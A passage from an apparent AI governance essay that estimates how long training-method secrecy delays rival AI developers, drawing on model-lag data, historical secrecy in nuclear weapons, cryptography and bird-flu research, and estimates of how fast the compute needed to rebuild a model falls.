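The models named in the table are both Chinese and open-weight, so the lag of open-weight models is hard to separate from the lag of Chinese models. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese models have lagged by an average of 7 months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14 months. The gap may soon grow. *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* (Ahmed, 2026) reported in late November that Chinese models could fall up to 9 months behind, under pressure from export controls and a crackdown on distillation.

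How far Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2026, trails the leading American models depends on the task. Its published scores are close to theirs. In *On Kimi K3*, thezvi estimates that it is at least four months behind overall, with a median guess of six, and closer in post-training than in pretraining. In the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company network, while the strongest American models completed 28.5. K3 did complete the whole attack, which would have taken a human expert about 20 hours, in one attempt out of ten. The assessment also tested the models on 41 flaws in the software that runs web pages' code in the Chrome browser. K3 never produced the most serious kind of exploit, which lets an attacker run any program, while the strongest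 models did so for 20 of the flaws.

These lags are weaker evidence about leaked methods than they seem, partly because followers have less computing power. GPT-5, from August 2025, scored 150 on Epoch's index, and Kimi K2.5, from January 2026, scored 148. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 took 6.6 × 10²⁵ operations to train, though it marks the figure as speculative, and that K2.5 took 5.8 × 10²⁴, about an eleventh as many. If methods improve threefold a year, less than six months of progress would cut the computation needed by a factor of about 1.7, so something else must explain the rest of the difference. Moonshot, K2.5's developer, may have had better methods than OpenAI, trained on the outputs of other companies' models, or concentrated on skills that the index measures. The same lag could therefore occur whether Moonshot's methods were ahead of OpenAI's or well behind them.

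A developer can use distillation to get some of a stronger model's abilities without learning the methods that produced them. Buck therefore thinks the followers are further behind in methods than in ability.

Public tests can also mislead, since developers can prepare for them. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found that open models lag by four to six months on benchmarks with public questions and by eight to ten months on private ones. CAISI saw the same pattern in GLM-5.2. On a well-known public test of software repair, GLM-5.2 scored 75 percent and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 81. On CAISI's own unpublished test, in which a model translates a program into another programming language, they scored 42 and 78. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, suspects that Moonshot tuned K3 to benchmarks too. Some developers acknowledge that they are behind. CFR's *DeepSeek V4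 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* quotes DeepSeek's admission that V4 trails the best models by three to six months, though CAISI estimated a longer lag.

Another problem is that the comparisons count from a model's release, whereas a secret begins when somebody discovers the method. R1 arrived four months after o1-preview but at least 14 months after Q*. scaling01 also points out in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that a single number doesn't show differences between skills. A model may have caught up in coding while it remains behind in other things.

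The time others have taken to catch up with the leading companies puts an upper limit on what secrecy has achieved so far. Whatever those companies have managed to hide, others have reached similar abilities on most tests in well under a year.

### What insiders know

Buck tries to measure the secrets more directly by comparing two sources of information. One is a job at a leading AI company, with access to everything an employee normally learns. The other is a crystal ball that shows what a well-connected outsider will know a certain number of months from now. Buck estimates that the two would be equally useful if the crystal ball saw 2.5 months ahead, and the AI company employees Buck asked gave a similar median answer.

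The estimate is based on comparing three kinds of inside knowledge. Insiders see new models early, which used to be a large advantage. OpenAI, for example, finished pretraining GPT-4 about seven months before releasing it. Competition now makes companies release most models soon after testing them. Insiders also know about new algorithms and network designs, but Buck considers these the least important of the three and doubts that companies have much "secret sauce", because open-weight models are so close to theirs. The most valuable inside knowledge is about safety: how companies train a model's character, what goes wrong, and how they fix it.

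Someone trying to rebuild a system might value these things differently. Buck was asking what would help make AI go well, so he gives little weight to a trick that halves the cost of training but doesn't help anyone judge whether a model can be trusted. A competitor would pay a great deal for that trick. The figure is also one person's guess, and it applies to someone who already talks to AI company staff all the time. The gap would be wider for a group without such contacts.

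One person who replied to Buck has the impression that laboratories have kept many trade secrets, and can't reconcile this with how close open models are to the laboratories' own. They suggest three explanations: distillation may contribute more to open models than people think, open models may be worse than they look, or the secrets may not matter very much. All three could be partly true, and the results on private tests give some support to the second.

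If Buck is right about which knowledge commercial secrecy keeps inside the leading companies, outsiders can learn how to make a model capable from papers and open-weight releases, but they learn much less about how those companies make one behave well. Someone who rebuilt a dangerous model from public knowledge could then end up with most of its abilities and a poorer version of its restraints.

A spy may not need to recruit many people. Buck guesses that a single technical employee at an AI company knows more than half of what the chief executive knows and an outside researcher doesn't, even though companies already restrict some information to certain employees.

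### AI agents that reproduce research

A written description of a training method is useful to anyone who can turn it into working code, and AI agents increasingly can. CORE-Bench tests whether an agent, given the code and data behind a published paper, can rerun the code and confirm the results. According to Anthropic, agents succeeded about 20 percent of the time in 2024 and had essentially solved the benchmark fifteen months later. However, rerunning existing code is the easy part of replication, and a rebuilder working from a leaked idea would not have the code.

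PaperBench, which OpenAI published in April 2025, tests whether AI agents can reproduce machine-learning research without the original code. An agent gets 20 papers and has to write the programs and run the experiments itself. Graders check the results against 8,316 requirements. The best agent at the time met 21 percent of them. On a smaller set of papers, researchers who had doctorates or were working towards them reached 41 percent after 48 hours of work.

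A benchmark from researchers at Meta, published two months later, comes closer still to measuring how much it helps to know a secret method. It is based on a public contest to train a small model of the GPT-2 family as fast as possible. An agent starts from one record-holding program and tries to match the speed of the next. Without any hint about what had changed, no agent recovered more than about a fifth of the improvement. With detailed descriptions of the change, the best agents recovered somewhat less than half, and agents still made many mistakes implementing it.

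Those results are from early and mid-2025, and agents have improved a lot since. Claude Mythos Preview, from April 2026, could work on software tasks that take people at least 16 hours, close to the longest its testers could measure. Open-weight models have gained some of the same skill. Clark reports that Kimi K3 wrote a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions for AI chips. The compiler's output ran about as fast as that of standard tools, and sometimes faster. K3 also designed a simple chip in 48 hours without human help. These are Moonshot's own demonstrations, and they don't show that K3 could manage a large training run, but they involve the sort of specialised engineering that used to require a rare and expensive team.

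As AI agents get better at implementing methods from brief descriptions, tacit knowledge should protect those methods less. A thief who overhears a three-line idea can give it to an agent, whereas five years earlier the thief would have needed to hire people who could make it work. Agents also make independent discovery easier, at least for methods like R1's, where a program can check whether a change has helped.

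The leaders have the same tools and more chips to run them on, so they may discover new methods faster than others can copy them. Buck expects insiders' advantage to shrink in the near term and then perhaps grow sharply, if one company's AI speeds up its research so much that it is no longer under pressure to release its best models. The company would release models later, and gossip might stop. Two months of inside knowledge would also cover much more progress than it does now.

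### How many months secrecy buys

The case of the reasoning models suggests that if people can recognise an idea in a product, secrecy protects it for roughly four months after the launch. The same idea might stay protected for perhaps a year if the developer launched nothing. One case can't support a precise figure. DeepSeek was unusually able, and a more complicated technique would have taken longer to rediscover.

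When several laboratories have the same idea, it stays secret only until one of them reveals it, as happened with the Chinchilla scaling laws. A single company can do almost nothing to prevent this, though governments might be able to.

Secrets that leave no visible trace probably last longest. Even the developers of open-weight models usually keep their mix of training data secret, and the leading companies have revealed little about how they do character training. Nobody has measured how long such secrets last. Rivals who never learn them may still do nearly as well with a mix of their own, so a secret can last a long time without delaying them much.

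These periods translate into modest differences in computing power. If methods improve threefold a year, an outsider who is 2.5 months behind needs about 25 percent more compute than an insider for the same result, rising to about 45 percent more at four months and two and a half times as much at ten months. These are averages, and a breakthrough can be worth far more. Epoch AI thinks reasoning gave a much larger boost than most other innovations, so a laboratory would gain most from hiding an innovation of that kind.

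This evidence comes from companies that wanted to sell products and move quickly, and that recruited researchers who talk to their friends. None of them is known to have worked under RAND's strictest security level, and nobody has tested Plan A's guess that confining researchers to guarded sites would keep most new methods from leaking. Stronger measures might keep a method secret for years if nobody else was close to finding it.

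A laboratory that deletes a dangerous model before announcing it can keep the training method secret more easily than one with a product on sale, but only while it stays silent about what it found. Regulators and other laboratories would want to know what it found, if only to avoid making the same model by accident.

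## What secrecy achieved in nuclear weapons, cryptography and biology

AI companies have mostly kept secrets to stay ahead of competitors. In other fields, governments and scientists have tried to hide knowledge because it was dangerous, and enough time has passed to see how long their secrets lasted.

### Fission research before the Manhattan Project

In January 1939 physicists learned that a uranium nucleus can split when a neutron hits it. If each split released enough neutrons to cause more than one further split, an explosive chain reaction might follow. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian refugee in New York, had worried about something like this since 1933 and wanted to keep the findings from Nazi Germany.

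Szilard and his friends proposed that physicists keep sending papers to journals, to establish who discovered what first, but that editors delay printing them. Laboratories in the United States, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts privately. As Weart recounts in *Scientists with a secret* (1976), Enrico Fermi's first response was "Nuts!", but he agreed to hold back his group's measurements. Leading British physicists also supported the plan.

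Frédéric Joliot's team in Paris did not agree to stop publishing. They could hardly believe that everyone would keep to an unprecedented agreement promoted, as far as they knew, by two refugees. They also worried that they might have trouble raising money for nuclear power if others published first, and they thought a bomb was many years away. Publication continued for about another year.

A second attempt at secrecy worked. In April 1940, the physicist Gregory Breit proposed a committee to review sensitive papers. Journal editors sent it any uranium paper they had doubts about, and the members advised whether to print it. Smyth, in *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes* (1945), the US government's official history of the bomb, calls the arrangement "very successful in preventing publication", though it was voluntary. It was easier to carry out than Szilard's plan because it covered only American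 journals, and war work soon absorbed most of the physicists who might have written such papers. The withheld papers were published in 1946, according to APS News (2024).

By 1940 physicists knew that fission releases two or three neutrons and which form of uranium splits most easily, but the committee could still keep later discoveries secret. Weart lists discoveries that went unpublished that spring, including that carbon is suitable for slowing the neutrons in a reactor and that reactors can produce plutonium, which also works in a bomb. Publishing the American result on carbon might have corrected German physicists, who measured carbon themselves, wrongly concluded that it was unsuitable, and relied on heavy water, which was very scarce.

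But ceasing to publish can also reveal a secret. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that Western journals no longer carried papers on fission, guessed the reason and wrote to Stalin. An AI laboratory that suddenly stops publishing on a topic could alert its rivals in the same way.

### What the Smyth Report gave away

The US government released Smyth's history within days of the bombing of Nagasaki, for two reasons, according to *The Smyth Report* (Wellerstein, 2017). The scientists who proposed it thought citizens needed basic facts to make decisions about atomic energy. General Leslie Groves, who ran the bomb project, wanted its roughly 500,000 workers to know what they could discuss. They were free to talk about anything in the report, but revealing more might break the Espionage Act. Groves feared that without a clear boundary, many small leaks would destroy secrecy.

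The report could include only facts that were already known, fairly obvious or of no real use in producing bombs. It therefore explains much more physics than chemistry or engineering. For example, it leaves out how the barriers that separated uranium at Oak Ridge worked, and the unexpected effect of xenon that nearly prevented the plutonium plant at Hanford from operating.

Soviet engineers found the Smyth Report useful as a checklist of problems and as a textbook for new workers. In *Publication of the "Smyth Report"* (1962), Smyth defended the decision to publish it. In his view, "the great disclosure" was the bombing of Hiroshima, which showed that an atomic bomb could be made. More secrecy might have delayed other countries by a few months, or even a year or two. The United States never officially released information about the hydrogen bomb, and the Soviet Union built one quickly anyway.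 The report allowed Americans to hold an informed debate about whether civilians or the army should control atomic energy.

Smyth was defending his own work, and he admitted that nobody could separate the effect of his report from that of Soviet spies. But the report is a precedent for a middle course in AI, because Groves and Smyth published the principles and kept back the engineering. Plan A would go further and publish nearly all training methods so that outsiders can judge regulators' decisions.

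### A bomb design from the library

In 1964 Livermore Laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons, began the Nth Country Experiment to test how far a country could get in designing a nuclear weapon without secret information (National Security Archive, 2025). The laboratory asked two physicists who had just finished their doctorates to design a bomb from open sources, and a third joined later. They could communicate with the supervising committee only in writing, so that nobody could give them hints through facial expressions.

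After about three person-years of work, they had designed a plutonium implosion bomb, in which ordinary explosives squeeze a ball of plutonium until a chain reaction starts. A veteran weapons designer told them it would have exploded with roughly the force of the Hiroshima bomb. Unlike the wartime scientists, they knew that a bomb was possible and could read two decades of published research on explosives and reactors.

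They were also in the top quarter of American physics PhDs and could use Livermore's computers. Nobody built their bomb. A real country would still have needed plants to make the plutonium. The experiment's estimate for these was about $60 million, plus $10 million a year for fuel and several hundred staff.

The government also failed to hide how a hydrogen bomb works. In 1979 it went to court to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from printing an article in which Howard Morland had deduced the basic design. It won a temporary ban but dropped the case months later, after others had published similar material. The lawsuit drew attention to the article and in effect confirmed some of Morland's guesses, as MacKenzie explains in *Knowing Machines* (1996). A student working for the American Civil Liberties Union also found a detailed 1956 weapons report, which officials had declassified by mistake,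 on the open shelves of the library at Los Alamos, where the first nuclear bombs were designed.

A government that tried to suppress a particular AI paper would face the same problem, because people would learn from the attempt which paper to read.

### Why a design is not enough

Although bomb designs have been public for decades, only nine countries have nuclear weapons. Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi, who studied weapons laboratories at the University of Edinburgh, think tacit knowledge is part of the reason. In *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?* (1995), they even argue that the world could "uninvent" nuclear weapons, because the practical skills would die with the people who have them.

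In 1942 Robert Oppenheimer, the future director of Los Alamos, thought that about six people could solve the theoretical problems of designing a bomb. Less than three years later, the laboratory had about 3,000 technical staff, many of them working on engineering tasks that the physicists had underestimated. Decades later, American weapons designers told two researchers that a new colleague needed five years to become useful and perhaps ten to be fully trained. One designer had tried to put everything into a classified textbook and failed.

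Their most persuasive evidence is how long other countries took, even with help:

| Country | Start to first test | Help with the design |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 3 years | None |
| Soviet Union | 4 years | Detailed description from the spy Klaus Fuchs |
| Britain | 5 years | More than 20 scientists who had worked at Los Alamos |
| France | 5 years | None known |
| China | about 9 years | A little Soviet data on implosion |

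The British wanted to build an exact copy of the Nagasaki bomb and compiled a manual from memory. But none of them knew how to make a crucible that molten plutonium would not damage. They also could not cast the explosive charges precisely, so they filled the gaps with adhesive tape. They eventually had to change the design.

MacKenzie acknowledges several weaknesses in this evidence. All these countries also had to produce their own plutonium or uranium, so nobody can tell how long the design alone would have taken. The first tests in the foreign programmes known by the mid-1990s all seem to have succeeded, which counts against the view that written knowledge is nearly useless. The American designers had a reason to emphasise experience, because many of them opposed a ban on nuclear tests. No country has tried to build a crude bomb as quickly as possible with material it already had.

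Equipment that early builders had to make for themselves is also now for sale. Iraq bought furnaces, presses and high-speed cameras, and its scientists searched the literature thoroughly. But in 1991, after about 15 years, it still had no finished design, mainly because it lacked skilled people, though an Israeli air raid had also destroyed its reactor. Dennis (2013) concludes in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* that a lack of tacit knowledge probably won't stop a weapons programme, but it causes early failures, raises costs and gives other countries more time to react.

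Machines can also replace skills. Dennis gives the example of PCR, a technique for copying DNA. At first each laboratory relied on one technician with "golden hands" to make it work, and now laboratories buy a device that does it. AI agents may similarly automate much of the skill involved in training models.

Tacit knowledge is also a weaker barrier in AI because engineers can restart a failed training run from a checkpoint, whereas a failed nuclear test uses up material that took years to produce. Deleting one model does not make its developers' skills fade, because they use those skills on the next one. Only a long halt to all large training runs, like the one MIRI's researchers propose, might make the skills fade as MacKenzie and Spinardi hope.

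### Cryptography

The National Security Agency (NSA) intercepts foreign communications for the US government, so it had good reason to keep strong encryption from spreading. The law had classed cryptography as a munition since 1954, and exporting it required a licence.

In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published the idea of public-key cryptography, which lets people exchange secret messages without first agreeing on a secret key. A year later, Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman found a practical method, now called RSA. An example with tiny numbers shows how little there is to hide:

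1. The recipient chooses two prime numbers, 5 and 11, and keeps them secret. She publishes their product, 55, and another number, 3.
2. To send her the number 7, someone raises it to the third power, which gives 343, divides by 55 and sends the remainder, 13.
3. She raises 13 to the power of 27, divides by 55 and gets a remainder of 7, the original message.

She chose 27 because 3 × 27 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by (5 − 1) × (11 − 1), or 40. An eavesdropper who knew the two primes could also work out 27. Finding the primes is easy for 55, but extremely hard when they have hundreds of digits.

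In 1977 an NSA employee warned an engineering society that discussing cryptography research at international meetings might break export law. Researchers presented their work anyway. The agency later persuaded some academics to submit papers for review before publication, but the RSA encryption method had already been published.

Strict secrecy would not have worked for long either. Mathematicians at GCHQ, Britain's equivalent of the NSA, had discovered the idea of public-key cryptography by 1970 and a version of RSA in 1973. The agency kept both secret until 1997, but outsiders rediscovered RSA about four years after GCHQ found it.

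The export controls lasted longer. Into the 1990s, American companies usually had to weaken the encryption in software they sold abroad, often by limiting keys to 40 bits. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, and in 1995 a French student found one in eight days by trying them on about 120 workstations. In 1991 Phil Zimmermann had released PGP, a free program with strong encryption, and it soon spread abroad. Opponents of the controls printed encryption code in books and on T-shirts. In 1993 the government proposed the Clipper chip, which would have encrypted calls strongly but allowed police with a court order to listen in. The government dropped the proposal after a public outcry.

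A federal judge ruled in 1996 that source code is speech protected by the First Amendment, and an appeals court took a similar view in 2000. The Supreme Court has never decided the question, which would arise again if the United States banned the publication of AI training methods. The government dropped most of its export restrictions in 2000 because online shopping needed strong encryption, which foreign companies could sell if American ones couldn't.

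The controls delayed strong encryption in ordinary products for several years, which was part of what the NSA wanted. They also did lasting damage. In 2015 researchers found that attackers could make many websites fall back on the weak keys once required for export, because programmers had never removed support for them.

### The bird flu papers

H5N1 bird flu has killed about half of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely spreads from person to person. In 2011 Ron Fouchier's team in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's team in Wisconsin each created a version that spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. That December a US advisory board asked *Science* and *Nature* to publish the conclusions without the details that would let someone repeat the work.

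The journals were willing to consider this if health officials and researchers who needed the details could still get them, for example to check whether the same mutations were appearing in wild birds. Nobody had a system for deciding who qualified. Fouchier had already described his results at a conference, and other scientists had copies of the manuscripts. In February 2012 a meeting at the World Health Organization favoured full publication. In March the board read revised versions and changed its mind, voting unanimously to support publishing Kawaoka's paper and 12 to 6 to support publishing Fouchier's. Both papers had appeared by the end of June, so the dispute delayed them by about half a year.

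Pausing the research was easier than hiding the results. In January 2012 flu scientists agreed to stop such experiments for 60 days, then extended the pause to about a year while they discussed safety. From 2014 to 2017 the US government withheld new funding from some experiments that could make viruses more dangerous. This gave university laboratories, which depend on public money, a strong incentive to stop, but a similar measure would matter little to AI companies that pay for their own research.

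In 1974, scientists called for a pause in some kinds of genetic engineering until they could agree on safety rules, which they did the next year at a conference in Asilomar, California. Meanwhile, the Soviet Union was building a secret biological weapons programme that eventually employed tens of thousands of people. It had signed a treaty banning such weapons, but the treaty had no inspections. A voluntary pause can work among people who share its purpose and publish their results, but it does not stop a government that wants biological weapons.

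### Four differences that matter for AI

The cases differ in whether a builder needs a scarce material, how compact the secret is, how many customers want the technology and how many groups are close to discovering it.

| Case | Scarce physical input | What there is to hide | Commercial demand | Groups near the discovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb, 1940s | Plutonium or enriched uranium | Simple principles, a great deal of engineering | Little for weapons | A few countries |
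| Public-key cryptography | None | A few lines of mathematics | Very strong by the 1990s | Several within a few years |
| H5N1 studies | Virus samples and a secure laboratory | A few mutations and a laboratory method | Little | At least two |
| Leading AI models, 2026 | Large numbers of chips | Anything from a short idea to a huge codebase | Very strong | Several companies, months apart |

Whether a technology can be contained seems to depend mostly on whether it requires a scarce input. Bomb designs leaked to the Soviet Union before the first test, and students could later work out much of the rest, yet every country still had to produce plutonium or enriched uranium. Cryptographers needed only ordinary computers, so once a method was public, there was no other barrier to using it. AI falls between the two. A model that takes eight chips to train is much closer to cryptography, while one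 that takes 29,000 has a physical barrier somewhat like a bomb's, although chips, unlike plutonium, can be bought or rented.

A leaked method can also weaken controls on materials. After the war, the United States and Britain tried to buy up the world's best uranium ore. The ore left to the Soviet Union made enriched uranium slow and expensive to produce, but it was good enough for making plutonium, and Fuchs's information showed how to build a plutonium bomb. The stolen design therefore weakened the control of ore. A leaked training method that halves the number of chips needed would weaken chip controls in the same way. This supports restricting training methods as well as chips, at least when the methods save a lot of computing.

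AI methods vary in how compactly they can be described. The scoring rule behind DeepSeek-R1 is about as short as RSA, and secrecy would probably protect it about as poorly. A large training system with thousands of undocumented choices is more like the engineering that Smyth left out of his report and that other countries took years to recreate.

Commercial demand makes long-lasting secrecy much harder in AI. Few companies lost money because of controls on nuclear weapons, but the encryption controls angered an entire industry, and AI is now far more valuable than encryption software was in the 1990s. Demand gives companies a reason to guard their methods from each other, but also a reason to sell products that reveal what is possible and to oppose any rule against selling them.

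The number of competing groups may be the hardest problem. Szilard's 1939 plan to withhold fission research from publication failed because one team in Paris refused to take part. The review committee succeeded a year later because most of the leading researchers published in the same journals and wanted the same side to win the war. AI companies in the United States and China have no such common purpose, though they might find one if a dangerous model frightened them all.

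## How fast the compute needed for a rebuild falls

Chip controls can hold back a rebuild only while training a dangerous model takes more chips than most people can get. The number of chips needed falls every year because developers find better training methods and data. MIRI's draft agreement assumes a threefold fall each year. Newer estimates range from about sixfold to sixtyfold. How long chip controls would work varies by several years depending on which rate is right.

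### How researchers measure the fall

Algorithmic progress is the yearly fall in the compute needed to reach a fixed level of ability. To estimate it, researchers need to know how many operations each model's training took, how capable the model is, and when it came out. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* describes two ways to calculate the rate from these facts.

The simpler way to measure the decline is to pick a level of ability, find each model that reached it with less compute than any model before, and draw a line through a plot of their compute against their release dates. If the least compute used to reach that level was 10²⁵ operations one January and 10²⁴ the next, the rate is tenfold a year. The other way is to fit a formula linking ability, compute and time to the data. Data for both methods is scarce because many developers don't disclose how much compute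 they used, and most tests become too easy within a few years.

The standard estimate, from a 2024 paper by Anson Ho and others, is that the pretraining compute needed for a given performance fell about threefold a year between 2012 and 2023, the same trend as the eight-month halving time in RAND's study. Their data exclude post-training, which now matters a great deal, and end before developers began training models to reason at length. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and its reasoning model o1 had almost the same pretraining loss, yet GPT-4o scored 127 on Anthropic's index of ability and o1 scored 142.5. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score on Epoch's own index began to rise almost twice as fast in April 2024.

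Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, tried to get around the problem of tests that become too easy. They collected 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 tests and put all the models and tests on one scale, using this formula:

expected score = σ(steepness × (model's ability − test's difficulty))

Here σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 100 percent. A model whose ability equals a test's difficulty should score 50 percent. Because the tests overlap, the formula can compare an old model with a new one even if they never took the same test.

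Each model's ability then goes into a second formula:

ability = k × log(training compute) + b

The number k describes how much ability rises with more compute, and b is the quality of the methods and data. If b rises in one year by as much as a sixfold increase in compute would have raised ability, progress is sixfold a year, which is roughly what Ho and colleagues found. The result depends heavily on k, which they estimated from only 12 models in three generations of Meta's Llama family.

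Formulas of this kind can also contain doubtful assumptions. An earlier paper by Epoch AI's essayist assumed that all laboratories have equally good methods at any one time, which is plainly untrue. A critic has calculated that correcting this could reduce the growth rate by a factor of up to nine.

### Estimates for followers

The risk of a rebuild depends heavily on how quickly followers can reach an ability that somebody has already demonstrated. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) calls this catch-up progress and distinguishes it from frontier progress, which is the improvement that better methods bring to the best models. Catch-up may well be faster, because followers know that the goal is reachable and can train on the outputs of models that have already reached it.

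The MIRI post applies the line method to models from 2023 to 2025, using compute figures from Epoch AI and ability scores from an index that averages ten benchmarks. The author drew a separate line for every fifth point on the index, and the slopes ranged from a twofold to a 30,000-fold fall per year. The median was a 16-fold fall. An average that gave more weight to the levels with better data was 57-fold, rounded to 60 in the post's title.

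The Chinese company Alibaba released Qwen3-30B-A3B about seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B. The newer model performed better, although it took only about a tenth as much compute to train. A tenfold fall in that time is equivalent to about fortyfold a year. However, the newer model reasons at length before answering, so it uses many more tokens and costs more to run. This extra cost probably matters less to an attacker who needs the model for a few tasks than to a company with millions of users.

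One reader objected that two inefficient models produced most of the result. The developers of Llama 3.1 405B and of Grok 3, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, are widely thought to have made up for weak methods with a lot of compute. If so, when a later model matches them with much less compute, the drop mainly reflects how wasteful they were. The objection is plausible for Llama, which took eleven times as many chip-hours as DeepSeek-V3 for similar or worse scores.

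The author reran the analysis without either model. The average fell from 57 to 44, and the median stayed at 16. The reader then withdrew the claim but still distrusted the method, because removing two models had noticeably changed the average and the individual slopes varied so much. The reader also pointed out that developers of later models have had more chance to train for the tests. But both agreed that threefold is too low for catch-up. Their forecasts for the following year were close, since the reader's implied a fall of about 13-fold and the author's 20-fold.

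The author gave an 80 percent chance that the true rate lies between 2 and 200. Epoch AI's essay, which tries to count all training compute including post-training, gives a guess of 10, with an 80 percent range of 2 to 50. A rate of 10 to 20 therefore seems a reasonable guess for a competent follower, although 5 or 40 would not be surprising. All these figures rest on benchmark scores, which can overstate what a copy trained with less compute can do.

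### From rates to years

If a system took C operations to train and the need falls by a factor of g each year, then after t years a rebuild takes

C ÷ gᵗ

operations. The time until the need has fallen a hundredfold is log 100 ÷ log g. The table gives this time for four rates. Its last column starts from a model that took 10²⁶ operations, or about 29,000 H100 chips running for 100 days, and gives the time until eight such chips could do the job in the same 100 days.

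| Fall per year | Need halves every | Years to a hundredth | Years until eight chips are enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 7.6 months | 4.2 | 7.5 |
| 6-fold | 4.6 months | 2.6 | 4.6 |
| 16-fold | 3 months | 1.7 | 3.0 |
| 60-fold | 2 months | 1.1 | 2.0 |

If the compute needed for a rebuild falls threefold a year, the largest cluster that is safe to leave out of MIRI's proposed chip register shrinks from 16 chips to about five in the first year. If it falls sixteenfold a year, the limit shrinks to one chip in the same time.

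The highest rates can't last long. If the compute needed fell sixtyfold a year for four years, a model that once took 10²⁶ operations to train would take about 8 × 10¹⁸. That is a fifth of what Google's researchers used in 2017 for all the experiments in the paper that introduced the transformer, whose models could translate between languages but do little else. Below some amount of computation, a model can't learn everything it needs to. The rates come from only two or three years of data, so projections for the next year or two are much more reliable than those in the last column of the table.

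Cheaper chips shorten the wait further for a builder limited by money. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) cites a finding that the computing power per dollar of machine-learning chips doubled about every two years between 2006 and 2021, or grew by a factor of 1.4 a year. This gain multiplies the gain from better training methods. If methods improve threefold a year, the cost of a given ability falls about 4.2-fold a year, and a training run that costs $140 million today would cost $1.4 million in 3.2 years instead of 4.2. If methods improve sixtyfold a year, cheaper chips bring that date forward by only about a month.

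The cost of training image recognition programs has already fallen this much. In 2017, training a program to correctly classify 93 percent of the pictures in a standard test cost more than $1,000. By 2021 it cost $5, a 200-fold drop in four years.

### Gains that depend on scale

The formula assumes that a new method saves everyone the same proportion of their compute, but many methods help more in larger training runs. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates this with invented numbers for the mixture-of-experts design that DeepSeek-V3 uses. The design might make a run of 10²⁰ operations 1.1 times as efficient and a run of 10²⁵ operations four times as efficient.

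As Epoch AI explains, Hans Gundlach and colleagues trained transformers and an older kind of network, the LSTM, at a range of sizes for *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025). The transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as the LSTM with 10¹⁵ operations and 26 times with 3 × 10¹⁶. Extending the trend to 10²³ operations gives a total gain of more than 20,000-fold. Most of that comes from the switch to the transformer and from the Chinchilla scaling laws' better balance between model size and training text. The other changes the researchers tested added little.

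On this account, much of the measured progress came from applying a few older ideas to ever larger models. But none of the experiments used more than 10¹⁸ operations, so the figure for 10²³ depends on the trend continuing over a further 100,000-fold increase in compute.

Steven Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, concludes from this work that the eight-month halving time is mostly an artefact. If the transformer's advantage over the LSTM were ten times as large at the scale of 2025 as at the scale of 2018, a statistician who looked only at compute and scores would record a tenfold improvement in methods over those seven years, even if nobody had invented anything. Byrnes estimates that, apart from the transformer itself, improvements to the core learning algorithm since 2018 come to less than tenfold in total, or about 30 percent a year. He attributes much of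 the remaining progress to better data, and some to engineering that keeps chips busy, which can bring no further gains once chips are in use all the time.

Byrnes's test case is nanochat, a small public project that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge questions. Training GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019, and training nanochat costs $73, a roughly 600-fold drop. Byrnes suggests that this could break down into sixfold from cheaper hardware, fivefold from better algorithms, 2.5-fold from engineering and eightfold from better data. Only the algorithms and the data reduce the number of operations. Together they reduce it 40-fold in seven years, or about 1.7-fold a year, well below every rate in the table. The breakdown is a guess, but the total saving is real, for a model small enough for a hobbyist to train.

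A commenter thought Byrnes had underestimated the gains from better algorithms. Gundlach's team tested six innovations, but the field has produced more than 40. One of the untested ones, a rule for adjusting weights called Muon, roughly doubles efficiency by itself. The commenter also cited Gopher, a 2021 DeepMind model that matched two families of models from 2023 on a test of common sense with about a tenth of their compute and without distillation. Byrnes thought Gopher's data could explain its advantage, since it trained on about 20 times as much text from books. He had first put the core gains at three- to fivefold, but raised this to tenfold after comments on his draft. One of Gundlach's co-authors added that their paper covers only the period up to mid-2023 and that later inventions are important too.

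This dispute matters most for small builders. If the gains depend mainly on scale, they shrink just as a rebuild comes within a small builder's reach, and the times in the last column of the table are too short. If the gains come mainly from data, a small builder can get most of them, at least where someone has published the data. Nanochat, for example, is trained on a filtered public collection of educational web pages. Epoch AI thinks data better explains the most recent progress, because models improved over the past year without much growth in training compute. The MIRI post also includes some very small models that match much larger predecessors on its index, including one with only 1.2 billion weights.

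Both explanations are probably partly right. A rebuilder with a few hundred chips may therefore catch up about as fast as the higher estimates suggest, while one with eight chips has to wait longer than those estimates suggest.

### How much compute it takes to find a new method

Researchers need chips to test their ideas, so limits on compute might also slow the discovery of better methods. In *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, Josephson asks a similar question, whether the most important advances take a large amount of compute to demonstrate, and treats it as central to whether AI could rapidly improve itself.

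In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) examined 36 pretraining innovations used by the developers of Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each innovation, he estimated the total number of operations in the experiments of the paper that introduced it, and the computing power of the hardware. The transformer paper's experiments took about 4 × 10¹⁹ operations, and each model was trained on a single machine with eight chips. Nine of the 36 innovations took almost no operations, because they were faster ways of doing the same mathematics and their inventors could show that they worked without training a whole model. Some of these nine still needed many chips for a short test.

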